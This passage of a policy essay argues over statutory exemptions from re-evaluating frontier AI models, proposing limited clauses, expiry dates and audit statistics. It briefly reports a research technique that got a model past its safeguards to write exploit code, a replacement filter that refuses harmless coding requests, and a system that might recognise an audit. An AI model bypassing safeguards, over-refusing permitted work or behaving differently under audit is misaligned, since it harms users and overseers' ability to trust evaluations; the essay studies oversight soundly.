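The letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the same code. Anthropic is not a neutral judge, though it also says that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards and thought them very strong. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but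 also refuses more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

The procedure was also unpredictable. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the decision and did not need to. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes policy in private letters to single companies. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and received no such order.

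This is good evidence that developers need predictable rules, but it does not show that they need exemptions. A clause deeming Fable 5 to meet section 10 would not have stopped the letter, because the Commerce Department was using its export-control powers. A newly discovered way around a model's safeguards is also an ordinary reason to re-examine the model. Anthropic objected to how the government did this, and asked for a statutory process "that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in which the government could still block unsafe releases.

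A published severity scale would help with that. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must do to use it, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. A developer that knew which scores would lead to a new review could plan for one.

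Exempting a system from later reviews would not rule out arbitrary demands on its developer, because officials who can suspend a model by letter don't need to wait for a scheduled review. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer might still object that each review gives officials another opportunity to make such demands, which is a fair point about badly run reviews.

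### Too few evaluators

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, made up of a $10 million appropriation and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years, according to the think tank IFP. The Commerce Department said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $26 million a year to run basic evaluations, and $84 million to do all the work the administration's AI Action Plan assigns it. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, a request it prepared before the release of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a larger centre that would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up.

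The centre is short of stable leadership as well as money. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in November 2026 it still had no permanent leader, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months.

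Because there are so few evaluators, reviewing Model A takes time away from testing a model that nobody has tested. Suppose the centre can do one more review this month. Model A has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and Model C, which is new, has a 4 percent chance of causing the same loss. If a review would prevent half of such losses, reviewing Model A is worth $5 million and reviewing Model C is worth $20 million, so the centre should test Model C.

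However, this is only a reason to evaluate other systems before Model A. A statutory exemption would still apply when the centre had staff to spare, or when new evidence had made Model A the top priority. The centre needs the freedom to set priorities, and the exemption would reduce it.

Retesting should also be cheaper than testing for the first time. IFP expects many tests to be usable for years before they need major updates. Running them still takes skilled people, who may have to read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to find out whether the model failed or the question was faulty.

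Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the federal government cannot build AI regulatory expertise in days or even months, so it should start before the need is urgent. Routine retests of familiar models would be a fairly safe way for new staff to learn. A legislature that cancels them because evaluators are scarce may prolong the shortage.

### Repeating the same work

Some duplication is wasteful. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI, including six state bills and the EU's code of practice. All nine would have developers adopt a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. The details vary, with the EU code covering large-scale manipulation, for example, while the state bills concentrate on catastrophes. Illinois requires outside evaluation, but legislators in California and New York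 removed that requirement before the bills became law.

A developer may therefore have to prepare much the same document for several authorities. A law can fix this by letting developers submit the same report to all of them, with a supplement for each authority's additional requirements. This would help every developer, and the law would not have to name Model A.

Repeated testing can help because a second team may notice what the first one missed. Suppose each review has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous capability. If two teams work independently, the chance that both miss it is 9 percent. If the second team runs the same tests in the same way, the chance stays close to 30 percent. Amazon's researchers found their technique after many other people had spent weeks attacking Fable 5, even if what they found was minor.

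The objection to duplication is strongest against an exact repeat, with the same weights, tests and setup, because reviewers learn almost nothing from one unless they doubt that the first team did its work properly. The objection supports skipping such a repeat entirely.

### Early testing and urgent repairs

A promised exemption might persuade developers to submit their models for testing sooner, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let CAISI test models before release without receiving an exemption in return. ExecutiveGov reports that the agreements also allow tests after deployment and that developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards. A developer that expected the results to decide whether it got a lasting exemption would have a reason to offer less access.

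These companies may not be cooperating entirely by choice, given what Kessler said. Sexton also warns that any of them can leave a voluntary scheme. Smaller or foreign developers might need more encouragement to cooperate, and the suspension of Fable 5 gave them none, because months of cooperation had not protected Anthropic. OpenAI said that oversight like the government's limits on GPT-5.6 "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

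Developers who test early should get a dependable benefit in return. An agency could promise to accept their results for a fixed period, or to review tested models before others. Either promise would be worth having and would still let the agency run a new test when it had a reason to.

A law could delay security fixes if it required an evaluation before every change, as the strict version of deVadoss's configuration digest would. A yearly retest of a model already on sale would not cause this delay, because the developer can install repairs during the test. An exemption can itself delay repairs if changing the model puts the exemption at risk. For decades, owners of old American power plants have had to weigh repairs against the risk of losing an exemption.

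### The economics of grandfathering

Economists have long debated whether people who complied with an old rule should have to comply with a new one. Louis Kaplow's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986) treats a change in the law as a business risk, like a fall in demand. If the government protects owners from that risk, they have less reason to prepare for it. For example, a company that knows existing factories will be exempt from future pollution rules may build a dirtier one. Similarly, Model A's developer has less reason to work on a danger that regulators are only starting to study if Model A will never be tested for it.

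Steven Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) makes a good economic case for some exemptions. Someone who has already paid to comply with an old rule may find it very expensive to comply with a new one. Suppose a $10 million filter removes 90 percent of a factory's smoke and a $12 million filter removes 95 percent. A new factory pays an extra $2 million for the better filter, but a factory that already has the $10 million filter must pay the full $12 million for the same improvement. It can therefore make sense to require the better filter only in new factories.

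Shavell's argument applies to expensive remedies, such as retraining Model A from scratch, but hardly to an evaluation, which costs about the same for an old model as for a new one. A legislature could therefore require evaluation of every model but require less of an older model's developer in response to the results, for example by accepting a filter or restricted access instead of retraining.

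Power plants show the effect of a lasting exemption. Under the Clean Air Act of 1970 and its 1977 amendments, new plants had to meet strict federal limits, but existing plants were exempt unless their owners made major modifications. The exemption made it cheaper to keep an old plant running than to replace it.

In *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue used data from 1969 to 1983 on 44 electric utilities to estimate that the unequal treatment had made their generating equipment about three years older on average. But they did not find that the older equipment had a statistically significant effect on emissions.

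James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012) that owners of the coal plants most at risk of losing their exemption cut capital spending after the government began to enforce the rule on modifications more strictly. Emissions did not clearly change. But a later study by Sylwia Bialek, Jack Gregory and Richard Revesz, *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler*, found that the exemption caused coal boilers to run more, survive longer and emit sulphur dioxide at higher rates.

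There is good evidence that such exemptions keep old equipment in use and discourage owners from improving it, but the evidence on how much extra pollution results is mixed. The effect would probably be smaller for the most advanced AI models, because competition forces their developers to replace them far more often than a utility replaces a boiler. The effect could be larger among customers. A hospital that has built its records system around Model A might keep using it for years if Model A is cleared and its safer successor is not. An end date for the exemption would remove most of that incentive.

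### New competitors, deadlines and political favour

An exemption for existing models can also protect their developers from competition. Suppose a review costs $12 million, which is 0.12 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 24 percent for one that earns $50 million. If the larger company's model is exempt and the smaller company's equally capable model is not, the law puts the smaller company at a disadvantage without making anyone safer.

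The larger company can fairly reply that it paid for its own review in March, so its only advantage is avoiding requirements added since then. Those may be very minor, or they may include the most expensive test. Most bills also exclude small developers by setting thresholds for computing power or revenue. If the cost of reviews still keeps competitors out, the government could charge small companies less.

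Developers may also hurry to qualify before stricter rules arrive, as the EU's postponement now encourages sellers of hiring systems to do. A centre that has completed only about 40 evaluations could not handle ten companies in the last month before a deadline without testing less thoroughly. A clause that names weights reviewed last March cannot cause a rush by itself, because nobody else can qualify, but it might lead other developers to expect a clause of their own. Some hurry is useful because it leads to earlier testing, provided that developers earn credit for what the tests found and not for when they were done.

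Naming a product also makes it easier for officials to do favours. In late June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain partners to use Mythos 5. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that those partners no longer needed a licence. Days later Lutnick said his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Both clearances named the product, and Sexton complains that the administration never explained why the controls ended.

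The Center for American Progress warns that under such a system a president could approve a model from a company his family had invested in and hold back a competitor's. The example is hypothetical, and the organisation accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But recent changes at CAISI make the worry more serious. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, and some people think the move could bring the centre more attention and money.

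Ending exemptions would not end favouritism, because officials could still review one company strictly and another leniently. A statute that names Model A is at least public, unlike a private letter. Private reviewers would put some distance between the White House and the decision, but Bullock expects auditors whom developers choose and pay to compete to give developers the least trouble, unless a regulator sets and enforces standards for them. Whoever decides, published reasons and a right to go to court would do more to prevent favouritism than either an exemption or a ban on exemptions.

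### When another evaluation pays for itself

The arguments so far do not say how large a risk has to be before a new evaluation is worth its cost. A simple calculation can help. Another evaluation of Model A pays for itself when

h × a × L > C

where h is the chance that the model causes a serious harm before the next review if nobody looks again, a is the chance that the evaluation averts the harm, L is the loss, and C is the cost of the evaluation.

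Suppose the loss is $1 billion, and the evaluation has a 50 percent chance of averting it and costs $12 million. The break-even chance of harm is 12 / (0.5 × 1,000), or 2.4 percent. The table changes one figure at a time. All the numbers are invented, and nobody knows the chance of harm for any real model.

| What changes | Break-even chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4% |
| The loss is $100 million | 24% |
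| The loss is $10 billion | 0.24% |
| The chance of averting it is 10% | 12% |
| The chance of averting it is 80% | 1.5% |
| The evaluation costs $1 million | 0.2% |
| The evaluation costs $50 million | 10% |

The size of the loss can matter most, but it is harder to estimate than the cost of a retest. Dividing CAISI's $15 million for one year by its 40 evaluations gives $375,000 per evaluation. The true average could be a few times higher, because the work took more than a year, and the developer has costs too. Still, on these figures, a government retest might cost closer to $1 million than $12 million.

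The developer would calculate this differently because it pays much of the cost but might bear only part of the loss. If it expected to pay for a tenth of a $1 billion disaster, its own break-even point would be 24 percent, so it could sincerely consider a worthwhile review a waste of money.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose an evaluation has a 5 percent chance of getting a safe model suspended, at a cost of $100 million to the developer and its customers. That adds $5 million to the expected cost and raises the break-even point from 2.4 to 3.4 percent. With a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, the break-even point is 6.4 percent. Clear standards for suspending a model make evaluations more worthwhile by reducing false alarms, which is another reason to answer the Fable 5 problem with better rules.

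The choice is rarely between a full review and nothing. Suppose a short retest costs $1 million and has a 30 percent chance of averting the loss, against $12 million and 50 percent for a full review. With a loss of $1 billion and no false alarms, the expected net benefits are:

| Chance of harm | No evaluation | Short retest | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0 | −$0.7 million | −$11.5 million |
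| 1% | $0 | $2 million | −$7 million |
| 3% | $0 | $8 million | $3 million |
| 10% | $0 | $29 million | $38 million |

At 3 percent, a full review is better than no review, but the short retest is better still. The full review is best only above 5.5 percent, because it costs $11 million more and adds just 20 percentage points to the chance of averting the loss. The short retest is best between about 0.33 and 5.5 percent. The arguments about scarce evaluators, early testing and security fixes apply in this wide middle range, since they are all reasons to make a review shorter or schedule it better.

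Doing nothing is best when a new evaluation has less than a 0.33 percent chance of averting harm. This could be true of a small model whose abilities are far below any dangerous level, or an old version with only a few users and no access to anything important. Exactly repeating an earlier test isn't worthwhile either, even for a dangerous model, because the repeat has almost no chance of averting harm.

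An agency still needs evidence to put Model A in the lowest row, and that evidence becomes weaker as people find better ways to use the model. Suppose the agency estimates the chance of harm at 0.1 percent in March, and a new tool raises that chance to 1 percent in November. By these figures, skipping the retest is right in March but a $2 million mistake in November.

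## What limits could a law put on such an exemption?

A law can let Model A skip a retest in March and still require one in November if the clause specifies what the exemption covers and when it ends. The original Model A clause does neither. The redraft below adds numbered conditions, each of which prevents a particular failure but has a drawback.

### The system, the duties and the uses

> (1) The weights whose fingerprint appears in the March report are deemed to meet section 10(a)(1) to (3), as in force on the date of that report, but no other duty.

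A law could identify the exempt system by a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's file that in practice changes if anyone alters the file at all. This would stop the developer from selling a retrained model under the exempt name. But even harmless retraining would end the exemption, so the developer may put off useful improvements.

The March report also has to describe the setup around the weights, in a record like deVadoss's configuration digest. Developers can easily leave this vague. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the reviewers could not tell whether "AI model" meant only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and guardrails.

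Paragraph (1) also lists the duties, so Model A must take any test the legislature later adds as section 10(a)(4). Before the vote, someone has to compare the March report with each listed duty. The developer also loses its protection from future rules.

> (2) Paragraph (1) applies only to the uses in Schedule 1, while the safeguards in Schedule 2 are operating.

A law could limit the exemption to the safeguards and uses listed in a schedule. Otherwise, a company could clear a filtered office assistant and then sell the same weights, unfiltered, to run a chemical plant. The schedule has to be specific. DeepMind's argument covered "internal deployment", which could have meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

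If the exemption covers only a list of uses, the developer loses some customers while it waits for approval of new uses, and somebody has to check what customers do with the system. Nobody can check this once the weights are public, so an open model whose safety depends on filters could not meet paragraph (2).

### An expiry date

> (3) Paragraph (1) ceases to apply twelve months after the date of the March report, unless the agency renews it after a new evaluation.

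An expiry date keeps the exemption from continuing on outdated evidence just because nobody acts to end it. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for certificates issued by outside assessors. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products and four years for listed uses such as recruitment, and a provider can extend it only after a reassessment. Four years might suit a model far below every danger threshold, but it would be too long for one close to a threshold.

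Renewals take skilled people. The DeepMind review took six people about a day a week for three months, or about four person-months, and it covered only one argument about one kind of risk. At that rate, an agency with twenty cleared models would need about seven full-time staff to repeat such a review for each one every year.

If the agency fell behind, a developer could lose its exemption through no fault of its own. A single 90-day extension would deal with that. An open-ended extension would give developers the same reason to delay as drug companies had during the FDA's review of old medicines.

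An expiry date can also matter in court. deVadoss argues that running a system after a legally required record has expired should count as breaching a duty, so that an injured person would not have to prove that the company acted unreasonably.

### Events that reopen the March findings

> (4) The agency shall re-examine a finding in the March report if:
> (a) a critical safety incident involving the weights occurs;
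> (b) a repeatable test contradicts the finding;
> (c) a better test method casts serious doubt on it; or
> (d) the agency identifies in writing a serious hazard that the finding did not take into account.

The word "occurs" in (a) matters because the developer would benefit from keeping quiet if the exemption ended only when it reported an incident. A drawback of (a) is that some incidents reveal nothing new about the model. A theft of the weights, for example, makes the filters irrelevant but does not change what Model A can do. An incident here therefore leads to a re-examination and does not automatically end the exemption.

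Condition (b) covers a dangerous skill that someone discovers in, for example, month eight. A rival company could abuse this condition by paying for many tests with alarming results, so the agency needs time and staff to repeat each test before acting on the result.

Condition (c) covers cases where the test was at fault. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to state in advance what would make them reconsider a test, such as contamination, where test questions have leaked into a model's training data. Without (c), a score from a leaked test would stand until someone proved the model dangerous. But test methods improve all the time, so a developer could face a re-examination every month. The agency could reduce this burden by rescoring the old logs first and rerunning the model only if the finding still looked doubtful.

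Condition (d), on new hazards, is the hardest to draft because a legislature cannot list hazards that nobody has foreseen. The law has to leave the agency some discretion, which gives the developer less certainty. The requirement to describe the hazard in writing at least gives the developer a specific concern to answer.

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes revocable certificates for high-risk AI, has a similar list: incidents, inaccurate or incomplete evidence, changes beyond the approved scope, and new thresholds set by regulators. That list would cover a newly discovered capability in an unchanged model only if the regulator called the old evidence incomplete, so a law would be safer if it named new capability findings separately.

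### Monitoring, reasons and courts

> (5) The developer shall monitor the system in use, log every change to it, and report any event in paragraph (4) within 72 hours of learning of it.
>
> (6) The agency shall publish its reasons for renewing, re-examining or ending this exemption, and a court may review its decision.

The reopening conditions work only if someone notices the events that trigger them. The 72-hour limit comes from the FRONTIER Act, which would apply it to critical safety incidents. Monitoring is expensive and can mean storing private conversations, but a narrower log may be enough for systems that act in the world. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends recording the time, model version, sensor configuration, action, result and reason for any intervention.

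Publishing the reasons for an exemption makes it harder to favour a company quietly, but it could also reveal details that help attackers get round a safeguard. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce redact such details from its emergency orders, but would require a justification for each redaction.

Court review protects the developer if an agency ends the exemption without evidence, and could protect the public if the agency renews it without evidence. Court review also causes delay. Under the bill, an emergency order would stay in force during a lawsuit unless the court decided otherwise. If the same rule applied to Model A, its developer would gain nothing by drawing out the case.

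### Approval as a claim with an expiry date

In October 2026 deVadoss gave several of these conditions a mathematical form. He treats an approval as a claim that a system's failure rate is below a stated limit. The claim specifies:

- the exact configuration
- the mix of tasks the company expects
- the highest acceptable failure rate
- the accepted risk of error in the first audit and in later monitoring
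- the number of tasks for which the claim lasts
- the policies the system may follow
- a fallback that takes over when the claim lapses.

In his main example, the limit is a 5 percent failure rate. The auditor tests 400 fresh tasks and accepts at most a 2.5 percent chance of passing a system that is at or over the limit. The system may therefore fail no more than 11 tasks, or 2.75 percent. With 11 failures, the upper confidence bound on the true rate is about 4.9 percent. With 12, it is about 5.2 percent, which exceeds the limit.

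A system with a true failure rate of 5 percent would pass this audit only about 2 percent of the time, but many acceptable systems would fail it too. One with a true failure rate of 3.3 percent would pass 33 percent of the time. If the audit used 1,600 tasks and the permitted number of failures were recalculated, that system would pass 91 percent of the time. A regulator therefore needs more tasks to reject bad systems without also rejecting many acceptable ones.

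The claim also needs an expiry date because monitoring does not always detect when a system gets worse. deVadoss simulated 2,000 runs in which a system's failure rate rose halfway through. When it rose from 2 to 20 percent, the monitor raised an alarm in every run, after 55 tasks on average. When it rose only to 8 percent, still well over the limit, the monitor raised an alarm in 45 percent of the runs.

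To limit the risk from repeated audits, deVadoss gives each company one error budget to divide among its systems, so it could not get a fresh budget by splitting one product into several. He tested a scheme in which each pass earns the company more budget, and 92 percent of acceptable versions passed. The scheme limits the share of approvals that are wrong, but in the hard case at least one unacceptable version passed in 34 percent of the simulated sequences. That risk may be tolerable for customer service, but not where one wrong approval could lead to a disaster.

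The calculations assume that the configuration stays fixed, every failure does equal harm, graders make no mistakes and the system cannot recognise the audit. They also assume that the company declares its tasks honestly, though it has a reason not to. deVadoss's data are all simulated. In cases where the true failure rate was over the limit, declaring a flattering mix of tasks raised the chance of passing from 0.2 percent to 46 percent. He would penalise companies when the tasks they declare differ from those they get, and a heavy enough penalty almost removed the effect.

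An average failure rate can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a group accounts for 1 percent of the system's tasks, and the system fails on 15 percent of that group's tasks and 2 percent of the rest. It would still pass the 400-task audit about 85 percent of the time. An ordinary random audit would need about 31,200 tasks to give a reliable result for that group, but 312 would be enough if the auditor could pick out the group's tasks.

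The method is much less useful for catastrophic risks. Even a perfect score on 400 tasks shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.9 percent, which may still be too high if a single failure could be disastrous. For these risks, the exemption has to be based on findings about what the model can do.

### Three alternatives to an exemption

A legislature could instead require a short review limited to what has changed. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes this for robots, with targeted tests after minor changes and a renewed evaluation after changes to core behaviour or physical powers. It sensibly counts new users, new tasks and newly discovered hazards as changes, so the review can cover a model whose weights have not changed. A limited review works well for a new tool or filter, whose effects are fairly easy to trace, but retraining can affect almost anything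 a model does. *Towards Safe World Models* finds little direct evidence on automatic recertification of systems that companies update continuously. After retraining, the reviewer should therefore rerun a fixed set of tests covering every earlier finding.

The agency could also accept the March data but reach its own conclusion, as the NRC now does with reactors tested by other departments. American agencies do something similar when they buy cloud computing. The federal programme FedRAMP assesses the security of cloud services, and the U.S. Code requires agencies to use FedRAMP's existing assessments "to the extent practicable" when making their own decisions. For Model A, this approach would let the agency apply its own standard without repeating the tests. But the data must come from a comparable setup. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), which studied groups of AI agents, found that the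 rules of a deployment affect safety. It recommends rerunning the test procedure in each new deployment because the earlier results may not apply.

A third option is to replace "deemed" in paragraph (1) with "presumed, unless the agency finds otherwise". The FedRAMP law presumes that an earlier security assessment is adequate but lets agencies impose their own requirements where necessary (Inside Government Contracts, *FY2023 NDAA Makes Notable Changes to FedRAMP Program*, 2023). Under a presumption, the agency could act on a bad test result in November without first checking whether the result meets one of the conditions in paragraph (4).

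How much a presumption protects the developer depends on who has to prove what. A law that made the agency prove a model dangerous before ordering a test would repeat the mistake of the 1976 chemicals law. Aviation puts the burden on the company. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes a standard for software tools used in aircraft development, under which a company that changes a tool must show that the change does not affect the certification objectives. An AI law could require the agency to show a credible reason for doubt, and then require the developer to prove that the model complies.

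I expect most developers would prefer the exemption, but the presumption gives them much of the same certainty with less risk to everyone else.

### Who should start a new review

The developer will often learn of a problem first, but it has the most to lose from reporting it, so outsiders need a way to prompt a review. Under the FRONTIER Act, the public could report incidents confidentially, but the Under Secretary would have to review only developers' reports. For a cleared model, the agency should also have to answer any credible outside report within a fixed time, and give reasons if it declines to act. The agency itself should decide whether to reopen a case, since rivals have an interest in reopening it and reviewers paid by the developer may have an interest in leaving it closed.

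The agency should be able to act before there is an emergency. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wants the government to be able to make companies close safety gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. Paragraph (4) allows this, because it requires only doubt about a finding.

The bill may still change on this point. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Trahan was reworking the bill to expand incident reporting. She may proceed without Obernolte.

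### What happens to users in the meantime

A model can stay in use while it is reviewed again. Under the EU's *Article 36*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, certificates whose assessor loses its official status can stay valid for a time if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another assessor takes over and finishes its work within 12 months. A similar rule would work if the March reviewers turned out to have a conflict of interest, but not if a new test had found a real danger, because the authority could not then confirm that there was no risk.

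In that case, the agency could restrict the dangerous use and allow the others. The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act could apply to particular people, purposes or means of access, or only where a specified safeguard was missing. If Model A proved able to take over industrial networks, the agency could cut off its network tools while a hospital kept using it to write up notes.

Switching from an AI system to a human fallback adds staff costs. Suppose, as in one of deVadoss's simulations, that the system has started to fail 20 percent of the time and the fallback fails 1 percent of the time. Switching prevents 19 failures in every 100 tasks, so it is worthwhile only if the extra staff cost less than the harm from those failures. An agency that counted only AI incidents would overlook the staff costs and always want to switch the system off.

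Suspending a model also leaves its past work in place. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* gives the example of a coding agent whose code is already in products on sale. After a confirmed problem, the company would have to audit every released version that contains the agent's work and recall or repair products that fail.

### When the exemption becomes a review schedule

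With all six paragraphs in force, Model A is exempt only from a second review of the same findings within twelve months, and only while nothing has cast doubt on them. The expiry date in paragraph (3) makes the biggest difference, because the exemption now ends if nobody acts, instead of continuing as it did under the original clause. The clause now provides for a review every March, and an earlier one if something goes wrong.

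With these limits in place, there is little reason to name Model A. Any developer with a comparable report could follow the same timetable, so the legislature could write these rules into section 10 for every reviewed model. That would also avoid conflict with state bans on special laws and treat Model B's developer fairly. Such a law would give a company most of what it asked for if it mainly wanted to know when its next review was due, but almost nothing if it wanted to escape future rules.
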